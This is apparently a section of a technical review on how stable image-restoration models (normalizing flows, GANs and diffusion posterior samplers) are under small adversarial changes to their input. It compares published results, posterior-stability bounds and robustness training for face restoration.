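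They redesigned the network so that each layer amplifies changes less, and they added a penalty for places where a small change has a large effect on the direction of the flow. In testing, the attacker could only query the model, and the seed stayed fixed. The table gives the average gain over 3,000 faces and the largest gain, for attacks limited to a root-mean-square change of 2.55 grey levels.

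| Model | FID | Mean gain | Largest gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From the degraded picture | 37.05 | 0.52 | 1.74 |
| with penalty only | 35.31 | 0.56 | 1.58 |
| with new design only | 39.91 | 0.49 | 1.31 |
| with both | 40.77 | 0.47 | 1.16 |
| From pure noise | 40.24 | 0.23 | 0.95 |
| with both | 57.04 | 0.26 | 0.56 |

The model that starts from the degraded picture became more stable with little loss of image quality. Its largest gain fell by a third, while its FID rose by 10%. For the model that starts from pure noise, FID rose by 42% and PSNR fell by 2.3 dB. Its mean gain became slightly worse, and only the most sensitive cases improved. A seed therefore doesn't guarantee that robustness training will cause only a small loss of image quality.

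The conclusions of Ohayon and colleagues are harder to apply to flows once the effects of the penalty and the new design are separated. The penalty alone improved FID but raised the mean gain, and the new design accounted for most of the improvement in stability. One reason may be that the penalty had little instability to reduce, since the mean gain was below 1 before any robustness training, whereas the masked-face GANs had gains of roughly 24 and 34 without the penalty. Hotegni and colleagues also used a mild penalty, which applied only where the flow's direction changed by more than 12 times the size of the disturbance. The true gains are probably higher than those measured, because an attack with 20 rounds of two queries each is a weak search over a picture with nearly 800,000 values.

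Hotegni and colleagues didn't include a deterministic version of either model, so their experiment can't show whether the seed reduced the drawbacks of stability. They also don't report how much the outputs for one input varied before and after training. That comparison would test whether robustness training also increases variety in a network that already uses its seed.

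## How stable are posterior samplers and recent flow restorers?

A network with a random seed can vary its outputs without relying on tiny details in the input. How stable it can be then depends on the posterior. If a small change to the measurement greatly alters the distribution of plausible images, a faithful sampler must change its outputs just as much. Ohayon and colleagues' argument for stochastic networks therefore assumes that small changes to the measurement barely affect the posterior, which is true of only some restoration problems.

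### When the posterior itself is stable

The Wasserstein distance between two posteriors is at least the distance between their averages, so a change to the input that moves the MMSE estimate by 10 grey levels must move a perfect sampler's outputs by at least 10 on average. In the earlier blur example, where 1% of a fine texture survives and the sensor noise is only 0.1 grey levels, the MMSE estimator multiplies the measured texture by 50, and a perfect sampler has the same gain, whatever its seed.

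Altekrüger, Hagemann and Steidl (2023), in *Conditional Generative Models are Provably Robust*, give a condition for stability, which they take from a 2020 paper by Björn Sprungk. The log-likelihood, log p(y|x), must change at a limited rate as y changes. The limit may differ between images x, as long as its square has a finite average over natural images. Then, for all measurements up to a given size,

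W₁(p(X|y₁), p(X|y₂)) ≤ C · ‖y₁ − y₂‖

where W₁ is the plain version of the Wasserstein distance and C is a finite constant. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the log-likelihood contains the term −‖y − D(x)‖²/(2σ²), so halving the noise makes the rate four times as large.

In their example, the clean number lies near −1 or near 1 with equal probability, and each cluster has a standard deviation of 0.05. As y passes zero, the posterior shifts smoothly from one cluster to the other. For a single number with Gaussian noise, the W₁ distance between two posteriors equals the difference between their means, so the posterior shifts at a rate equal to the slope of the MMSE estimator.

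| Noise σ | Posterior shift per unit of input change, at y = 0 | Measurements within 0.1 of zero |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.0 | 4.8% |
| 0.5 | 3.9 | 2.2% |
| 0.2 | 22 | 6 in a million |
| 0.1 | 64 | practically none |

Less noise makes the posterior more sensitive at the midpoint, but it also makes measurements near the midpoint rare, because a nearly clean measurement shows which cluster the number came from. With blur, however, the fine texture of the picture remains uncertain even when there is almost no noise, and the gain of 50 applies to every measurement.

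Without noise, as in block averaging or masking, the condition fails because an image x can produce only the measurement D(x). The posterior may still be stable, but this result doesn't prove it. The four-way GAN experiment on masked faces and the super-resolution tests that followed it all used noiseless degradations, so the stability of the posterior is an assumption there. This is reasonable for masked faces, since brightening a chin by a few grey levels should hardly change which faces could fit above it. It is less reasonable for a barely legible number plate, where the same change could turn a probable 3 into a probable 8.

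### A guarantee for a single picture

Training minimises an average loss over many measurements, so a network could be close to the posterior on average but far from it for a particular user's measurement. Altekrüger and colleagues bound how far the network can be from the posterior for a single measurement.

Let ε be the average W₁ distance between the network's outputs and the posterior, and let a be the probability density of the user's measurement, which consists of n values. If the density changes gradually, it is at least a/2 throughout a small ball of radius r around that measurement. The ball has a volume of S·rⁿ, where S depends only on n, so it contains at least a share S·rⁿ·a/2 of all measurements. The network can't be bad everywhere in the ball without pushing the average error above ε, so for some measurement in the ball the error is at most 2ε/(S·rⁿ·a). Moving from there to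 the user's measurement changes the posterior by at most C·r and the network's outputs by at most L·r, where L limits how fast the output changes with the measurement for any seed. The user's error is therefore at most

(L + C) · r + 2ε/(S · rⁿ · a)

and the best choice of r makes this proportional to ε to the power 1/(n + 1).

The denoiser for single numbers shows when the bound is useful. In that example, a good sampler has L and C of about 0.5. If its average error is 0.001, the bound at y = 0 is 0.12, which is useful. At y = 5 the bound exceeds 800, which is too large to be useful when the clean numbers have a standard deviation of 1. Measurements at least that extreme occur about once in 2,500.

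For pictures, the exponent makes the bound useless in practice. A 4×4 colour picture has 48 values, so halving the bound requires dividing the average error by 2⁴⁹, or about 560 trillion. Altekrüger and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is a worst-case result and that large constants can make it impractical.

Their title also overstates the theorem. The proof assumes a limit L on the network's steepness, but training could still produce a network with an enormous L. They prove that a sampler that is accurate on average and not too steep is also accurate for each reasonably common measurement. An attack of length B then adds at most C·B, the amount by which the posterior itself could move. But a now refers to the attacked measurement, and the bound is weakest for pictures that no camera would produce, which include many attacked pictures. They note that this agrees with Hong and colleagues'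 finding that normalizing flows break down on unfamiliar inputs.

### Stable odds, unstable samples

An individual output can be unstable even if the posterior is stable. Suppose the clean numbers come from two clusters with centres 8 apart, and the clusters and the noise all have a standard deviation of 1. At the midpoint, raising y by 0.01 raises the probability of the upper cluster from 50% to 51%. A sampler can pick the upper cluster whenever a random number between 0 and 1 falls below that probability. The output then moves by 0.005 for 99% of seeds and jumps by about 4 for the other 1%.

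An attacker who doesn't know the seed can shift the odds by only one percentage point here, but one who does can look for pictures on which the seed lies close to the switching point.

A developer could make outputs repeatable without using one seed for every image by computing the seed from the input file. This is worse than a fixed seed because any change to the file redraws the seed, so an attacker could try random invisible changes until a suitable output appears, without needing a gradient. Such a system is deterministic but, like the zigzag, uses the fine digits of its input as a source of randomness.

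A sampler with a fixed seed is a deterministic network, so the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant applies to it. It can still be stable, because the bound depends on the joint quality of that one network, not of the sampler as a whole. In the unit square, a sampler that returns its seed as the height has a gain of 1 for every seed. Its outputs fill the square only when combined over many seeds. With the seed fixed at 0.5, they form a flat line at that height, as far from the true distribution as the outputs of the MMSE estimator.

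### A flow that needs no seed

Posterior-Mean Rectified Flow (PMRF) moves the posterior average along a learned path to a sharp image, and its ideal form doesn't need a random choice. When the image is a single number, the ideal output can be worked out exactly. The paths of a flow never cross, so the flow keeps its inputs in order, and optimal transport is the only order-preserving method with perfect perceptual quality. For the plain denoiser, the ideal PMRF is therefore Y/√2, which is perfectly stable.

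For two separated clusters, it is much steeper than a sampler. When the centres are 8 apart, its slope is 39, as calculated earlier, while a sampler's outputs move by an average of only 4.5 per unit of input change, the same as the MMSE estimate. A seed therefore helps most when the plausible answers are far apart with little in between, and hardly at all when they blend into one another.

Whether faces are closer to the first case or the second is partly an empirical question, and Hotegni and colleagues provide some data. They attacked eight published face restorers, including PMRF, the same way as their own two flow models, and kept each method's randomness fixed. Inputs and outputs are both 512×512 pixels, so the gains are already per pixel.

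| Restorer | Method | FID | Mean gain | Mean of worst 5% | Largest gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PMRF | flow from the posterior average | 35.84 | 0.47 | 1.46 | 2.91 |
| ELIR | flow on compressed features | 39.94 | 12.82 | 25.70 | 36.00 |
| RestoreFormer++ | retrieves stored facial features | 40.61 | 1.77 | 4.45 | 6.79 |
| OSDFace | diffusion in one step | 43.57 | 4.99 | 6.90 | 8.13 |
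| GFPGAN | GAN | 46.16 | 3.01 | 5.66 | 7.53 |
| FlowIE | flow from pure noise | 50.87 | 0.64 | 1.86 | 3.51 |
| CodeFormer | retrieves stored facial features | 52.52 | 2.44 | 4.58 | 7.17 |
| DiffBIR | diffusion in 50 steps | 57.66 | 0.90 | 2.89 | 10.28 |

PMRF has both the best FID and the lowest mean gain, without any robustness training. It is several times more sensitive in its worst cases than on average. This would be expected if a few faces lay near a gap between alternative restorations, but it could also have other causes. DiffBIR has an even longer tail, slightly shrinking the attacker's change on a typical face but multiplying it by ten on its worst face.

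Using a flow doesn't by itself make a restorer stable. ELIR is also a flow, and its FID is slightly worse than PMRF's, but its mean gain is 27 times as high. ELIR works on a compressed version of the picture and takes 5 steps where PMRF takes 100, but Hotegni and colleagues didn't test which difference matters.

### What a gain below 1 means

The flow that starts from the degraded picture had a mean gain of 0.52, which the new network design and the training penalty together lowered to 0.47. The flow that starts from pure noise had a mean gain of 0.23 without either change. Both models are deterministic once the noise is fixed, so these gains are surprisingly low if natural-looking deterministic networks have to be fragile.

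Hotegni and colleagues used the same starting noise for all 3,000 test faces, so the second model's FID of 40.24 describes the outputs of a single deterministic network. By FID, these outputs are more natural than GFPGAN's, yet the model's gain is about a thirteenth of GFPGAN's. So this level of plain perceptual quality doesn't seem to require fragility. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Ohayon and colleagues, which concerns joint perceptual quality. Plain FID doesn't measure whether the outputs for similar inputs are as varied as the true faces would be, and with one fixed noise pattern they probably aren't.

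These FIDs are also far from zero, partly because the test compares restored faces from one celebrity collection with photographs from a different collection. Even so, these restorers may all be too far from perfect for the lower bound to have any effect.

The bigger reason for caution is that the attack is weak. In each of its 20 rounds, it tries both adding and subtracting a random pattern, compares the results and changes the picture accordingly. The final change is roughly a mixture of 20 random patterns, in a picture with 786,432 values. A random pattern has only about 1/887 of its length in any particular direction. If a model amplified changes in one direction a hundredfold and ignored all others, a random pattern would produce a gain of about 0.11, and the best possible mixture of 20 patterns would produce about 0.5. A model can therefore have a mean gain below 1 under this attack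 and still be severely sensitive to a better-chosen change.

Some of these models also learned to remove changes that resemble the attack. The flow that starts from the degraded picture adds noise of 25.5 grey levels to its input, in training and in use, while the attack is limited to a root-mean-square change of 2.55 grey levels. Adding noise during training, or jittering, made accuracy-trained networks more stable, so it could explain the low gain just as well as sampling could.

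The added noise does provide one guarantee that holds for any network. Two slightly different inputs have overlapping distributions once fresh Gaussian noise is added to each, and nothing the network does afterwards can make them easier to tell apart. The probability of correctly guessing which input produced a given output is at most Φ(‖δ‖/2σ), where δ is the difference between the inputs and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. For this model, that bound is about 70% if every pixel changes by 0.03 grey levels and nearly 100% if every pixel changes by one level, so the guarantee is useful only for changes too small for an ordinary image file to record.

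The obvious next test would be a gradient attack, starting with PMRF. Its first stage is an ordinary network that predicts the posterior average, and super-resolution networks trained for the same goal had gains of about 16 under gradient attacks.

### Limits built into the flow

Hotegni and colleagues also derived upper limits on the gain. In the flow that starts from the degraded picture, two inputs that differ by δ start ‖δ‖ apart. Suppose that the flow's velocity never changes by more than ρ times a change in position. The gap then grows at a rate of at most ρ times its current size, so at the end it is at most

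e^ρ · ‖δ‖

In the flow that starts from pure noise, the paths begin at the same point, but the altered measurement keeps pushing them apart. If the velocity changes by at most ρ_c times a change in the measurement, the final gap is at most

(ρ_c/ρ) · (e^ρ − 1) · ‖δ‖

Making the model less sensitive to the measurement therefore isn't enough, since a large ρ can still magnify a small initial push.

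The limits are far above the measured gains. The training penalty allowed values of ρ up to 12, for which e^ρ is about 163,000. A flow with ρ = 12 could equally shrink every difference by that factor, because ρ measures how fast paths can converge or diverge.

The redesigned network deals with the problem of blocks that add their output to their input, each of which can double a change. Hotegni and colleagues replaced the sum h + F(h) with a weighted average,

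(1 − α) · h + α · F(h)

with α at most 0.1. If F has a constant of 1, so does the whole block, however many blocks follow. They also scaled down any layer whose estimated constant was too high. The estimates are approximate, though, and other parts of the network have no strict limit, so they claim no guarantee for the network as a whole.

Together, the new design and the penalty reduced quality more than the FID suggests. Precision fell from 0.38 to 0.27 for the flow from the degraded picture and from 0.34 to 0.14 for the flow from pure noise, so only about one in seven of the second model's outputs still looked like the reference photographs. Hotegni and colleagues describe the quality as competitive, which is fair for the first model but generous for the second.

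### Diffusion samplers that miss the posterior

The posterior stability described above helps only methods that sample from the posterior, and many diffusion restorers do so only approximately. At every step, the popular diffusion posterior sampling (DPS) method estimates the clean image, applies the degradation to that estimate, and corrects the picture to reduce the mismatch with the measurement. The exact correction would account for all the clean images that the half-denoised picture could turn into. DPS uses only their average, and related methods approximate their distribution with a Gaussian.

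*When, why, and how do diffusion posterior samplers fail?* (Burns and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) studied the consequences using finite sets of training images, for which the right answer can be computed at every intermediate step. The bell-curve methods tend to commit too early to one cluster of natural images. They then give clusters the wrong probabilities, and sometimes produce images from a cluster that the measurement rules out. In DPS, a poor value for the parameter that sets the strength of the correction can produce images that contradict the measurement or look unnatural. All this can happen even when the degradation is linear, the noise is Gaussian and the posterior has a single cluster, as long as natural images as a whole form several clusters.

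These failures occur without an attacker, and Burns and Fridovich-Keil didn't test adversarial attacks. Early commitment to a cluster could plausibly make a sampler sensitive, because a small perturbation at the right moment might determine which cluster the sample ends up in, but that remains to be tested.

Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Outlier-robust Diffusion Posterior Sampling for Bayesian Inverse Problems*, did ask how DPS responds to a changed measurement. For linear degradations with Gaussian noise, they prove that the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are, satisfies

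KL(outputs for y*, outputs for y) ≤ C · ‖y* − y‖²

where y* is the noiseless measurement. The bound covers changes in any direction, including the worst one. But it gives no value for C, and it grows without limit as the change grows.

They therefore tested two kinds of random corruption, heavy-tailed noise and outliers, meaning large errors in a few values. They also built a more robust variant that gives each measured value the weight

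w(r) = 1/√(1 + r²/c²)

where r is the mismatch at that value and c a threshold. In ordinary DPS, a value with ten times the mismatch pulls ten times as hard on the result. With the weights, the pull levels off. The table compares the two on 256×256 faces and on inverse scattering, which reconstructs an object from the way it scatters waves.

| Task and score | Sampler | Gaussian noise | Heavy-tailed noise | Outliers |
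| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inverse scattering, PSNR | DPS | 26.26 dB | 21.53 dB | 19.37 dB |
| | Robust DPS | 26.01 dB | 23.84 dB | 25.24 dB |
| Face inpainting, FID | DPS | 27.19 | 30.21 | 45.27 |
| | Robust DPS | 27.62 | 28.03 | 29.95 |
| Face deblurring, FID | DPS | 26.98 | 29.35 | 39.82 |
| | Robust DPS | 26.39 | 27.81 | 30.60 |

The weights do almost no harm under ordinary noise and prevent most of the damage from outliers. They would probably do little against an adversarial attack, because an attack that moves every value by one grey level creates no outliers.

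The damage from outliers also doesn't show that DPS is vulnerable to invisible changes. In a 256×256 colour picture, moving every value by one grey level gives about the same ‖y* − y‖² as switching just three values from black to white. A test with outliers in 1% of the values can involve a squared change hundreds of times as large as that one-level shift.

A stable sampler can also invent details. In *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates*, Jin, Tian and colleagues (2026) distinguish visible artefacts from realistic details that are absent from the true image, such as part of a pair of glasses, and can be detected only by comparison with it. They trace these realistic details to the step in which the diffusion model generates new content, before the correction towards the measurement. To counter this, they shift the partly restored image slightly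 against the direction of the model's update, compute a new update there, and apply it to the unshifted image.

On 1,000 faces with a large square missing, the remedy raised the PSNR of DPS from 19.72 to 20.40 dB but worsened its FID from 45.44 to 50.35. Viewers who could see the original preferred the new version for 102 faces and plain DPS for 10, with no majority for the other 888. This trade-off between accuracy and realism is common, and Jin and colleagues note that their outputs can look slightly smoother. On deblurred ImageNet photographs, viewers preferred the new version for 8 images and plain DPS for 3, with 989 ties, a difference that could easily be chance. The remedy makes the sampler less sensitive to disturbances in its own intermediate image, but Jin and colleagues did not test whether it also helps when someone alters the measurement.
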